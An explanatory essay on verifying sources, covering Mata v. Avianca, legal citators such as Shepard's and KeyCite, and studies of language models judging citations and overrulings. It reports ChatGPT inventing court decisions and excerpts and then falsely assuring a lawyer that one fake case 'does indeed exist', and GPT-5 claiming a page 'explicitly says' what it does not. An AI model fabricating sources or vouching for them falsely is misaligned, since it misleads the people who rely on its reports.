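# What Legal Citators, Medical Evidence Grading and Fact-Checking Teach About Source Verification by AI

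## What it means to check a source

Source verification means checking whether a document can be relied on before using it. Lawyers, medical reviewers and journalists have established routines for this. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do a good deal of the reading and citing that those routines cover. An early and well-known failure occurred in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury suit.

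Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as too late. On March 1, 2023, Mata's lawyers responded with a filing that cited decisions in which courts had supposedly paused the deadline because of a bankruptcy. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the filing, had got the decisions from ChatGPT, and Peter LoDuca, who signed it, had read none of them. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. The judge ordered copies, and Mata's lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. They later admitted that six of the decisions did not exist. In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), issued on June 22, Judge P. Kevin Castel found bad faith and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the truth in March or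 April. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named on the fake opinions.

Schwartz did do some checking. He knew of free websites where people can look up a decision by its citation, and before handing in the excerpts he looked for one of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. He found nothing and told himself that the case might be unpublished or hard to find.

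An invented case is the crudest way for a citation to go wrong and the easiest to catch. Anyone who means to rely on a source has five things to find out:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it support the claim that rests on it?
3. Does it still stand?
4. How strong is it?
5. Is it independent of the other sources?

*Varghese* failed the existence check, although it looked real. It had a docket number, a citation to the Federal Reporter (the printed series of US appeals court decisions) and the names of three real judges, one of whom sits on a different court. The docket number belonged to another case, and the volume and page fall inside another decision. The court's clerk confirmed that no party of that name had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010. A lookup therefore has to confirm that the name and number belong to the same case. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling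 Hallucinations* (2026), even Westlaw and Lexis, the big American legal databases, have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one that shares its citation.

The fake *Varghese* opinion also cited real cases. One was *In re Rimstat*, a 2000 decision about punishing lawyers for misconduct. The fake opinion cited it as authority on how a bankruptcy halts lawsuits, a subject the decision does not discuss. Other unsupported citations look right until someone reads the source. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI-written legal research reports in China, describes a report that cited a real appeal judgment for the view that a clause in a family property agreement was a gift contract. One of the parties had argued this, but the court rejected it.

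Li and colleagues divide support into fidelity and applicability. A citation has fidelity if the report describes the source correctly, and applicability if the source, correctly described, supports the particular claim. In their example of a citation that lacks applicability, a report cited a real statute on revoking gifts for an exception that the statute does not contain.

A decision can exist and support the point it is cited for, but no longer be good law, meaning that it has lost its legal force. Castel mentions that in 1993, in *United States v. Salameh*, a judge admonished a lawyer for not disclosing that an appeals court had vacated, or set aside, the only decision supporting his argument. Vacating a decision doesn't change its text, so the reader has to check a status record, a register that shows whether a document has been replaced, repealed or retracted, and from what date. Li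 and colleagues give an expired statute half marks for existence. This is workable as scoring, but it combines whether the statute exists with whether it is still in force, and those questions need different searches.

Checking a source also means judging how strong its evidence is. A doctor's account of one patient who recovered after taking a drug may be genuine, correctly quoted and never retracted, but it is still weak evidence that the drug works, because the patient might have recovered anyway.

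Two sound sources may also rest on the same report. In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported that a Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent in England's High Court, and that the reference had apparently come from an AI answer during an internet search. guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quoted the story three days later, so a reader who consults both has only one report. Schwartz checked *Varghese* with the same program that had supplied it. He asked ChatGPT whether the case was real and was told that it "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. Another of the fake opinions, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent.

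Some of these questions take more work to answer than others. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, written for the non-profit Free Law Project, Hicks (2026) includes a table that matches common mistakes with the checks that catch them. A database lookup catches a fake case, but only a careful read catches a real case that does not support the point. A citator, a service that tracks how later decisions treated a case, catches one that a court has overturned. Free Law Project's own lookup service checks citations against more than 18 million in its collection, but Hicks says plainly that it cannot determine whether a case supports the point it is cited for. Her table does not cover independence, which a lookup could not establish either.

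Three professions have each focused on a different part of the list. Lawyers use citators to find out whether a case is still good law. Medical reviewers face many studies of unequal quality and grade how far to trust the evidence as a whole, mostly with a system called GRADE. Journalists and fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar source by leaving it to see what others say about it, a habit called lateral reading.

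### How a language model comes to use a source

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model turns a text prompt into a text response. The model builds the response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next token given all the tokens so far, written Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), and draws the next token from that distribution. Developers set these probabilities by training the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit the text.

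What the model has learned about airline law is spread through those parameters, with no link to a source. When asked for a case, it produces the tokens that tend to follow such a request, namely a plausible pair of names, a volume number and a court. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that these belong to the same case. Engineers call the resulting inventions hallucinations. Schwartz's requests made matters worse because they all favored one side. He first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy paused the deadline, then asked for supporting cases, then for more cases. The chatbot, as Castel put it, "complied by making them up."

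With search, a program turns the user's question into a query, fetches documents from the web or a database, and places passages from them in the prompt before the model answers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and the passages are called retrieved context, to distinguish them from what the model learned in training. The model still predicts the next token, but the probabilities now also depend on the passages. For example, Free Law Project offers a connector that lets several popular assistants look up real cases in its database, CourtListener.

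Retrieval helps most with establishing that a source exists. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts its total at 2,334 in late November 2026. The quarterly number fell from 462 at the start of the year to 376 in the third quarter, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and thinks the total is small, all things considered.

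The decline is probably real for invented cases. It is weaker evidence about the other four questions, because the database includes only errors that somebody caught and a court then wrote about, and an opponent will notice a case that doesn't exist sooner than one that is misdescribed. Even counts of the caught errors differ. According to UNC Law Library's tally, in early June 2026 Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put its warning on 889 and Westlaw on 797.

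A research agent is a language model that searches, reads and writes a report over many steps with little human direction. It repeatedly writes a query, takes notes on the pages a search tool returns, and adds those notes to its context to help it choose what to look for next. By the time it drafts the report, it may be working from its notes, with the original pages no longer in its context.

Developers sometimes add a second model as a judge. The judge receives a claim and a passage from the source and returns a label such as "supports" or "contradicts". Li and colleagues use databases of legal sources to check whether a source exists, and a model judge to assess fidelity and applicability, which require reading. But the judge is also a language model and has learned beliefs of its own. *Judging Against the Reference*, a 2026 paper on model judges, examines cases where those beliefs contradict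 the reference answer the judge is given to grade by.

### When the page and the model disagree

Suppose a model learned in training that the deadline for some kind of lawsuit is two years, and a retrieved page gives three. Either the legislature has changed the rule or the page is wrong, and the page's wording may not show which. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists this as one of three kinds of knowledge conflict: context can contradict what the model learned, as here; two retrieved pages can contradict each other; or the model's learned knowledge can be inconsistent, so that it answers the same question differently when the phrasing changes. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) connects the last kind with facts that change over time or that people dispute, because the training text then contains more than one version.

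A language model often follows the text it is given over what it learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reviews earlier work in which supplied text displaced a correct learned answer even when the text had nothing to do with the question. A false passage that reads smoothly also misleads the model more easily than one in which somebody has swapped a name and left the rest incoherent. This makes checking sources harder, because a competent forgery is as fluent as a good summary.

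Researchers have found that some of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, favor the context, while others favor memory. *Memory vs. Context?* reports that these heads can trade roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly, so changing a single head may not steer the model reliably.

It is also unclear what the switch should do. Dahl and colleagues point out that when a prompt contains a falsehood, a response faithful to the prompt contradicts the facts. A model that always relied on its training would never be misled by a planted document, but it would miss every statute passed since its training ended. Robustness is how well a model keeps to a correct answer when given a false, outdated or misleading source. It is useful only if the model also drops a wrong answer when the source is right.

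### Why this matters for safety

People act on conclusions without checking the sources behind them. LoDuca testified that he had looked over the filing for flow and large grammatical errors, and that he had trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than twenty-five years. Someone who receives a finished report from a research agent is in a similar position, because the tool has usually been right and the report reads well. More can be at stake than a late injury claim. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes an appeal in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony.

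An agent can also carry the error into later steps, even if each of those steps is sound given the one before. Suppose the agent reads a false page early and notes its claim. Its next query uses the terms of that claim and brings back pages that make the same claim. If the judge then receives the false page as its reference, it will approve a sentence that matches the page.

Something similar happened to *Varghese* without any agent. Castel attached the fake opinion to his order as a warning and watermarked it to tell readers not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis initially added the full text and turned its citations into links, some of which led to other fake cases. Within a few days, both had replaced the text with images of the pages. The fix worked, and by June 2026, according to UNC Law Library, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a decision disciplining a lawyer.

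That case was famous, though, and librarians were refreshing the databases to see what would happen. Most false references get no such attention. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of them, and the rest remain in the literature that people and research agents search.

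## How legal citators work and how often they err

Lawyers use citators to check whether a case is still valid law. Citators exist because American judges decide cases largely by precedent, following what earlier courts decided on the same point of law. Whether a judge must follow an earlier decision depends on which court made it. Kirschenfeld (2016) explains in *Yellow Flag Fever* that state appeals courts follow their own state's precedents and may borrow from other states, while federal trial courts, called district courts, follow the Supreme Court and the appeals court for their region, or circuit. A decision of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, therefore binds a federal judge in Los Angeles, but a judge in Boston may find it persuasive or ignore it.

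A decision can lose its force when a higher court reverses or vacates it on appeal, which citators record as the case's direct history. It can also lose force years later, when a court deciding an unrelated dispute rejects the rule it applied. Treatment means how a later decision deals with an earlier one, such as by following, distinguishing, criticizing or overruling it.

An opinion often settles several points of law, and a later court may reject only one of them. The Eleventh Circuit decided *Mulhall v. Advance Security* in 1994 and overruled it on one point in 2003, in a footnote to *Manders v. Lee*. A later district court opinion still properly cites *Mulhall* as authority, with the standard note "overruled on other grounds." A lawyer who saw only the word "overruled" would have discarded a usable precedent, but citing *Mulhall* for the point rejected in *Manders* would have meant relying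 on law that was no longer valid.

### From gummed slips to colored flags

*Mastering the Lawless Science of Our Law* (Ogden, 1993) traces the American citator to a case that Simon Greenleaf, a Maine lawyer, argued in the early nineteenth century. He relied on an English decision that seemed to settle the case, but the judges told him it had no authority because another court had already overruled it. Greenleaf began collecting overruled cases and in 1821 published a list of about 600. The third edition, in 1840, listed 3,000.

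Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice, sent Greenleaf his own lists. Story had already proposed marking doubted cases with a D and overruled cases with an O. He recognized that the work was hard because a court might weaken an earlier decision on a single point, or discuss it at such length that a reader could not easily separate the doubts from the rest.

Samuel Linn, who published an index of Pennsylvania cases in 1857, explained that such a book can lead readers from a case to later decisions, whereas the citations in an opinion lead only back to the source of a rule. Linn marked a case as overruled only if a court had used that word, although he knew that courts had overruled many others in effect. Shepard's later adopted a similar policy. As of 1993, according to Ogden, it still did not list *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld racial segregation, as overruled.

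Frank Shepard, a law-book salesman in Chicago, is traditionally said to have started his citation business in 1873, but Ogden found a newspaper notice announcing his new office in September 1875. Shepard printed lists of later citations on gummed paper, for an office boy to cut up and paste into the margins of the law reports. The lists gave only volume and page numbers, so a lawyer had to look up every entry to learn what the later court had done to the case and on which point. Several rivals supplied that information. Ogden attributes Shepard's success to business sense: he planned to cover every state in one format and kept issuing supplements, while most competitors compiled a single volume and moved on. By 1903, three years after his death, the company had added letters showing how the later court treated the case and small numbers showing the point of law.

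Westlaw put Shepard's online in 1980, and Lexis followed. In the fall of 1997, Westlaw launched its own citator, KeyCite. Liebert (1999) reported in *New Shepard's vs. KeyCite* that Shepard's would leave Westlaw that July, which would force many users to choose between the two. Bloomberg Law, a third database, has a citator called BCite.

Shepard's was also the model for the citation indexes that scientists use. In the early 1950s Eugene Garfield was working on a project to index medical literature by machine when William Adair, a former vice-president of Shepard's, suggested indexing by citation. Garfield went to his local library to look at Shepard's and, according to the State Bar of Michigan, "screamed out 'Eureka!'" In *Citation Indexes for Science*, Garfield (1955) calls Shepard's "an invaluable research tool" and proposes the same arrangement for journals. Each article would have a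 code number, under which the index would list the codes of all later articles that cited it.

Garfield wanted scientists to see criticisms of a paper before they relied on it. He tested the idea by searching more than 500 articles in one journal for references to Hans Selye's paper on how the body adapts to stress. He found 23 articles that cited it, several of them only in their reference lists. His Science Citation Index appeared in 1963.

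His 1955 design, however, did not record treatment, meaning whether the citing author accepted the earlier work. Its codes recorded only the type of citing item, such as an original article, a review or an abstract. Readers could find criticisms of a paper more quickly, but they still had to work out which citing papers contained them. Such an index does not record a paper's current status, and scientists rely on other devices for that, such as retraction notices.

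### How a later decision becomes a flag

*Brandenburger v. Thompson*, a 1974 Ninth Circuit decision, is a useful example of the process. The court accepted the private attorney general theory, under which a judge could make the losing side pay the winner's legal fees if the cost of suing might otherwise deter people from enforcing an important public policy. In *Alyeska Pipeline*, decided in 1975, the Supreme Court disapproved the theory for federal courts. The same year, a federal judge in Ohio deciding *Clemons v. Runck* listed *Brandenburger* among five lower-court decisions that had recognized the theory, then noted that the Supreme Court had disapproved it.

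A citator first has to find the citation. *Clemons* contains the string "494 F.2d 885", which stands for volume 494 of the Federal Reporter's second series, page 885. Matching such strings is mostly mechanical. But when a court rejects a rule without naming the decisions that applied it, those decisions are overruled too, and the new opinion contains no citation to match. Librarians call this implicit overruling.

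Next, someone has to read the passage. The sentence in *Clemons* that names *Brandenburger* cites it only as an example, without criticism. The following sentence, which is about *Alyeska*, undermines *Brandenburger*. An editor who stopped at the citation would have recorded a neutral mention.

The editor then chooses a treatment label. The table lists four of the labels Shepard's used when Kirschenfeld studied it, with the signal assigned to each.

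| Shepard's label | When it applies | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguished by | The later case has different facts or calls for a different application of the law | Yellow triangle |
| Criticized by | The later court disagrees with the reasoning or result, though it may have no power to change the case's standing | Yellow triangle |
| Questioned by | The later court doubts that the case is still valid because of something that has happened since, such as an overruling or a new statute | Orange Q |
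| Overruled in part by | The same court has expressly nullified one or more parts of the decision | Red hexagon |

Shepard's recorded that *Clemons* "questioned" *Brandenburger*, while KeyCite recorded that it "disagreed with" the case. Kirschenfeld read the passage and accepted only the Shepard's label. The Ohio judge had pointed out that the Supreme Court had removed the basis for *Brandenburger*, but had expressed no opinion of the case.

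Such choices take legal judgment. LexisNexis (2024), which publishes Shepard's, describes a team of attorney-editors and a 29-step editorial process. Researchers now also use language models for this task.

The label must also lead to the right point of law. Publishers put headnotes, short numbered summaries of each point, at the top of an opinion, and citators use the numbers to show which point a later court discussed. For *Brandenburger*, the link should go to the headnote on legal fees, because *Alyeska* does not affect the rest of the decision. In 1992 a Shepard's executive told Ogden that the company could not begin matching headnotes until it received them from West, usually about three months after the decision.

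Finally, the service combines all the labels on a case into one signal. A much-cited case may have hundreds of labels, and the signal generally reflects the most severe one. *Brandenburger* got an orange Q from Shepard's and a yellow flag from KeyCite. Neither service gave it a red signal, although the Supreme Court had rejected its fee rule outright.

The signal does not show which point of law was affected. The CAUL OER Collective's *Using Case Citators*, a guide to legal research in New Zealand, explains that red means a later court has reversed, disapproved or overruled the decision on at least one point of law. A red case may therefore still be good law on the point a lawyer needs. vLex's *Treatment types* describes a display that summarizes less: for some jurisdictions, including the UK and Ireland, it shows how many documents cite a case and how many treat it positively or negatively.

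A signal can also be wrong when the label behind it is right. For *Mulhall*, Shepard's and KeyCite identified the same district court decision as the most negative. Shepard's recorded that it had "criticized" *Mulhall*, and KeyCite that it had "declined to follow" *Mulhall*. Kirschenfeld judged both labels accurate. But both services showed *Mulhall* in yellow, and neither ranked the 2003 overruling above this milder disagreement. Bad Law Bot, a much simpler tool made by the research company Fastcase, did find the overruling by searching opinions for stock phrases such as "overruled on other grounds".

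The absence of a signal means different things in different services. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (2026), a vendor's advertisement, compares the two services' signals in June 2026 on 1,000 cases from a single search for "admissibility of evidence". It reports that Shepard's gave a signal to 98.7 percent of the cases, while KeyCite left 77.3 percent unflagged. Most of the gap comes from different conventions. Shepard's uses green for positive treatment and blue for cases that later courts have analyzed, and those two colors cover 72 percent of the sample. KeyCite has no equivalent and leaves such cases blank. An agent that treated a blank KeyCite entry as missing data, or a Shepard's signal as a warning, would be wrong about most of these cases.

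### What happens when a librarian checks the labels

The main test of how well human editors do this work is Paul Hellyer's *Evaluating Shepard's, KeyCite, and BCite for Case Validation Accuracy* (2018). Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, started with 73 published Ninth Circuit decisions from January 1984, according to *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* by Filevine, a legal-software vendor. From the citators' entries for these decisions, he collected 357 citing relationships that at least one service had labeled negative. A citing relationship pairs an earlier decision with a later one that cites it.

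All three services labeled the treatment negative in only 53 of the 357 relationships, or 15 percent. Their labels matched on the kind of negative treatment in about 11 percent. Disagreement alone doesn't show which service was wrong, since a service may have labeled a harmless citation negative by mistake. So Hellyer read the opinions and judged each relationship himself. He found that Shepard's and KeyCite had each missed or mislabeled about a third of the negative relationships, and BCite more than two thirds.

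Kristina Niedringhaus, who reviewed the study for the online journal Jotwell, distinguishes the relationships that the services missed from those they mislabeled. The missed ones tended to involve unpublished decisions, which may matter less to a lawyer because they are not binding precedent under Ninth Circuit rules. Mislabeling, where the editors had found the later decision but misdescribed what it did, was the larger problem for all three services. The Supreme Court later overruled four of the cases in the sample. Every service recorded at least one of these overrulings as some other kind of treatment, and one service mislabeled three.

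Hellyer also found that a wrong label can lead to errors in other entries. Suppose an editor records an overruling as "distinguished", and a later judge mentions in passing that the old case no longer counts. A second editor checks the record, sees nothing serious, and labels the judge's remark neutral, thinking it a routine citation. The citator now has two entries that support each other, and both come from the first mistake.

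Hellyer could examine only relationships that at least one service had labeled negative. If all three missed an overruling, it never entered the sample, so the services may have missed more than he could count. The sample also came from a single month of one court's decisions. Those decisions had more than thirty years to collect citations, so the results may not apply to recent cases. The results are also eight years old and don't measure how the services perform now.

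It matters even more whether errors are counted by relationship or by case. A lawyer wants to know whether a case has lost its force, and a case can have many negative relationships. If a service misses one and catches another, the case still gets a warning. A service that misses or mislabels a third of relationships may therefore leave fewer than a third of bad cases without a warning. Some mislabeling would not change the signal at all, since Shepard's showed "criticized" and "distinguished" with the same yellow triangle.

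In some of the data behind Kirschenfeld's study, Bad Law Bot had marked 44,624 cases as having negative treatment, and Fastcase staff looked up 3,800 of them in KeyCite. KeyCite gave 3,465 a red flag, 227 a yellow flag and 108 (just under 3 percent) no flag. These were easy cases, because Bad Law Bot had found each one through a stock phrase that a judge had used, and some of the 108 may be Bad Law Bot's mistakes. Still, the result suggests that KeyCite seldom leaves a case unflagged when a judge has used a stock phrase to describe its negative treatment. The errors Hellyer found and Kirschenfeld's examples mostly involve reading and labeling less formulaic passages.

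Kirschenfeld asked whether labels are more accurate when editors choose them from a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of defined terms. Shepard's has such a list, ranked by severity. KeyCite took its phrases from the language of the opinions and published no definitions. He began with the 116 yellow-flag cases whose negative treatment came entirely from unrelated lawsuits. In 31 of them, both services listed the same later decision as the most negative. Twelve of these had identical labels, all "distinguished by", and two had nearly identical ones. In the other 17, the services described the same passage differently.

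Kirschenfeld read all 17 cases and judged the Shepard's label accurate in 11, the KeyCite label in nine, and neither in two. A difference of two cases in 17 is no evidence that one vocabulary works better, and he accepts that the results are inconclusive. The comparison was also uneven, because he could judge Shepard's labels against its own definitions but had to write the KeyCite definitions himself. When he checked another 19 Shepard's labels, 14 were accurate.

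His evidence about the signals is stronger. In the 116 cases, KeyCite's yellow flag covered 18 different phrases, while Shepard's orange Q appeared 20 times and meant "questioned by" every time. A reader can identify the kind of problem from the Q, but learns little more from the yellow flag than that the case needs checking. A program that reads only the signal would therefore lose more information with KeyCite, regardless of which service has better editors.

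### What a clean report is worth

A case with no citator warning is more likely to be good law, but how likely depends on how many of the cases lawyers look up are bad to begin with. Suppose that 5 percent of those cases are no longer good law on the point the lawyer needs, that the citator fails to flag a third of the bad ones, and that it never flags a good one by mistake. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 are bad, and about 17 of those show no flag. The 950 good cases also show no flag, so about 1.7 percent of the roughly 967 unflagged cases are bad.

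In general, if *b* is the share of cited cases that are bad and *m* the share of bad cases that go unflagged, then with no false flags

share of unflagged cases that are bad = *bm* / (*bm* + 1 − *b*).

All the inputs in this example are assumed. The third input is not Hellyer's rate, which combines missed and mislabeled relationships and does not count cases.

Even a citator that misses this many bad cases cuts the risk that an unflagged case is bad from 5 percent to 1.7 percent, and the check takes only a few seconds. That low figure depends largely on the assumption that most cited cases are sound. If 20 percent were bad, as might happen in a field where the law had recently changed, 7.7 percent of the unflagged cases would be bad. The risk also grows with the number of cases cited. A brief that cites 30 unflagged cases, each with a 1.7 percent chance of being bad, has about a 40 percent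 chance of containing at least one bad case, if the errors are independent.

Using a second citator should help, because the services often miss different things, though it won't catch an overruling that both have missed. Susan Nevelow Mart, another researcher who has compared them, was surprised by how little the cases she found through KeyCite and Shepard's overlapped. Filevine's letter quotes her advice to use several research sources.

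### Why lawyers check anyway

The vendors promise more than these studies support. Niedringhaus quotes the Shepard's product page: "Is it good law? Shepardize® and be sure." Lawyers have reasons to check their cases even if they doubt that promise. The American Bar Association's model rules require competent representation, which includes thoroughness and preparation. Kirschenfeld argues that citing a case without reading it almost certainly violates that duty, whatever flag the citator gives it. Niedringhaus notes that she and many other teachers and judges have warned lawyers that failing to use a citator can lead to a scolding from the judge, professional discipline or a malpractice claim.

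Jerry Giesler, later a famous defense lawyer, lost one of his early cases by relying on a decision that a higher court had reversed. The judge called him into chambers and told him, "Always Shepardize your case." Giesler didn't know what the word meant. According to Ogden, he afterwards kept two sets of Shepard's, one at the office and one at home.

Lawyers can also face discipline over the status of a real decision they cite. The Ninth Circuit once ordered a lawyer to explain why it should not discipline him for citing an unpublished decision. The decision was real and easy to find on Westlaw and Lexis, but the court's rules then generally barred citing unpublished decisions. Opposing lawyers, like Avianca's in *Mata*, are paid to look for mistakes and may catch a lawyer who skips the check.

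The check is also feasible because the documents that can overrule a case form a nearly closed set. Courts write them, a limited number of publications print them, and judges cite them by volume and page. When Garfield considered whether science could have its own Shepard's, he cited an estimate that Shepard's covered 30,000 cases a year from at most a few hundred publications. Science then had more than 50,000 periodicals and produced between one and three million articles a year. The printed court reports still have gaps, because legislatures can displace a decision by statute and some rulings are never printed.

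## Language models asked whether a document still stands

Software can do most of a citator's work of finding later decisions. Lawyers spend time reading and labeling those decisions, and Hellyer found the larger problem in that step, so it is the obvious one to give to a language model.

### Choosing a treatment label

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, used Hellyer's annotations as the answer key. They left out the relationships he had marked as ambiguous, which reduced the set to 329, and found the full text of the later decision for 239 of them on CourtListener. A model had to choose one label for each pair of cases, once from 16 narrow labels, such as "criticized by" and "questioned by", and once from five broad ones: invalidated, criticized or questioned, limited or distinguished, conflict noted, and neutral. Where Hellyer had accepted several labels, any of them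 counted as correct.

The models tested were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3 30B, a model with downloadable weights. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the broad labels, with 79.1 percent correct, and GPT-5-mini did best on the narrow ones, with 67.7 percent. These scores are less impressive because one answer dominates the set. "Limited or distinguished" was acceptable for 156 of the 239 relationships, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 65 percent. On the narrow labels, always answering "distinguished by" would have scored 55 percent.

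Lawyers most need the rarer labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly labeled 21 of the 30 "invalidated" relationships. GPT-5-mini recognized 13 of the 18 decisions that acknowledged an earlier overruling, but only two of the six that did the overruling. It found four of the 36 "criticized by" relationships and none of the nine "questioned by" ones, although Shepard's used the latter label to warn users about *Brandenburger*. Some of these misses are not really mistakes, because a model could give only one label and 46 relationships accepted more than one.

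Demir and Canbaz also scored how serious the errors were, on a scale from 1 for a neutral citation to 5 for an invalidated case. With the broad labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 0.39 steps on average. If its correct answers count as zero, its wrong answers were off by an average of nearly two steps. Two steps is the distance between an invalidated case and one that a court has merely distinguished.

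In one error, the model concluded that a later court had limited *Kail v. Heckler*, when the court had only rejected a claimant's overly broad reading of the case and left the precedent alone. Another error involved a bankruptcy court that wrote that the rule in *In re Matthews* led to "unintended and inequitable results" and declined to follow it. The model answered "criticized or questioned" and the answer key had "not followed", but a lawyer could defend either label.

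These scores are not directly comparable with those of the human editors at Shepard's and KeyCite, who missed or mislabeled about a third of Hellyer's relationships. The editors had to find the later decisions themselves, while the models were given them. The set also contains only relationships that some editor had already labeled negative. Demir and Canbaz describe the models' input inconsistently, both as the paragraphs that discuss the earlier case and as the whole opinion. If the models received only those paragraphs, a person had already picked out the relevant passages for them.

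### Finding what a decision overruled

In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. In each pair, a majority in the later case had expressly overruled the earlier decision. They gave the models the full text of the later opinion. The median opinion was about 17,600 words long.

When asked which case or cases the opinion had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete answer for 73 percent of the pairs and GPT-5 for 71 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 33 percent, and the other two models for almost none. Some answers were incomplete, such as one that named only *Gathers* when *Payne v. Tennessee* had overruled both *Booth* and *Gathers*. Others named a case that the opinion mentions for another reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite once answered that *Garland v. Washington*, decided in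 1914, had overruled *Miles v. Graham*, which the Court decided in 1925.

Zhang and colleagues then named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. The right answer was always "yes". GPT-5 answered "yes" 178 times, "no" 55 times and "unknown" three times. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "yes" 100 times, "no" five times and "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 scored higher, but Gemini's failures are safer because a lawyer who gets "unknown" will check.

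Both models were right every time when asked the reverse question, whether the older case had overruled the newer one. But a model could have answered correctly without reading the opinion, either by comparing the years given in the prompt or by always answering no.

The models also did worse on older cases. GPT-5 identified the overruled cases in 82 percent of the pairs since 1954, 54 percent of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35 percent of the earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined much less, from 75 to 65 percent. The oldest group has only 17 pairs, so its figures are rough, but a decline is plausible because old opinions use different vocabulary and citation styles. It also matters, because an old precedent may still be good law.

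All 236 pairs are easy in one respect, because the Court said it was overruling something. A phrase search like Bad Law Bot's could find many of the relevant sentences. The set contains no implicit overrulings, which human citators struggle with. However, the models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may well do better.

### Telling a related case from the right one

A model that reads for a citator also has to tell closely related cases apart, because a court that distinguishes or criticizes a decision is usually writing about the same subject. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested this within a larger study of whether citations support the claims they are cited for.

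In the main experiment, Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and introduced errors into some of them. Thirteen models, one of them in two settings, then judged whether the cited text supported the claim. When Verma substituted an unrelated case, the models caught 93 to 100 percent of the errors. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 percent in opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. In one example, the passage quotes a decision about Donald Trump's casino bonds as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context," but the page supplied to GPT-5 was about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something to the same effect.

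Verma built a smaller test for distinguished and criticized cases. Each test paragraph correctly cited a case, A, that had itself distinguished or criticized an older case, B. Verma then replaced A with B, which is a real case on a related subject, but the paragraph's claim rests on A. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 91 percent of the swaps where A had distinguished B and 81 percent where A had criticized it, and it rejected none of the valid citations in the comparison groups. GPT-4o's higher catch rates of 100 and 95 percent mean little because it also rejected about three quarters of the valid citations.

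Each group had between 17 and 37 citations, so a single answer changes a percentage by three to six points. For court opinions, at least, every model caught more of these swaps than of the wrong page numbers, although Verma suggests that the swaps may be harder to detect.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to check that any quoted words appear on the page and not to accept a citation just because the topic matches. Gemini 2.5 Flash then caught 78 percent of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 59 percent, but its false alarms on valid citations tripled from 12 to 36 percent. The other models all caught more wrong pages too, with smaller increases in false alarms. For quotations, an ordinary text search is a better remedy than a prompt. It would have shown that the quoted words were absent from the page in 92 percent of the cases where GPT-5 missed a wrong page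 and the passage contained a quotation.

Verma asks only whether the cited text supports the claim, not whether the case still stands.

### Most wrong citations name something real

A model needs the right authority before it can check whether that authority is current. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models cite the right authority from memory. Fifteen models answered questions about Colombian law without search or other tools. For 350 of the questions, a separate run of GPT-5.4 classified every numbered norm in the answers, such as a statute or an article of a code.

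The answers contained 5,140 such citations. Of these, 53.2 percent were correct, 45.2 percent named a real norm that did not support the claim, and 1.6 percent named a norm that does not exist. A perfect check of whether each norm exists would have removed about 3 percent of the bad citations and raised the share of correct citations from 53.2 to 54.1 percent.

A model can cite a real norm that is the wrong one. One of the hardest questions was which article sets out the requirements for becoming a conciliator, a kind of mediator. The answer is Article 28 of Law 2220 of 2022. A model that identifies the right law but guesses the article will almost always name one that exists.

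Models varied widely around the average. GPT-5.4 got 90.3 percent of its citations right, while Nvidia's Nemotron 49B got only 23.1 percent. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, so it could have favored its own answers. Manrique and colleagues compared its overall quality scores with those of human experts and found it harsher on its own answers than on most others, but they did not compare citation scores separately. A legal team did check the citations in a sample of answers, norm by norm. The team and the judge agreed on whether an answer contained a bad citation in 91 percent of the sample. In the rest, the team found a bad citation and the judge found none, so the true share of correct citations may be somewhat below 53.2 percent.

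Asking several models and taking the majority answer would not help much. On the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of all fifteen scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent.

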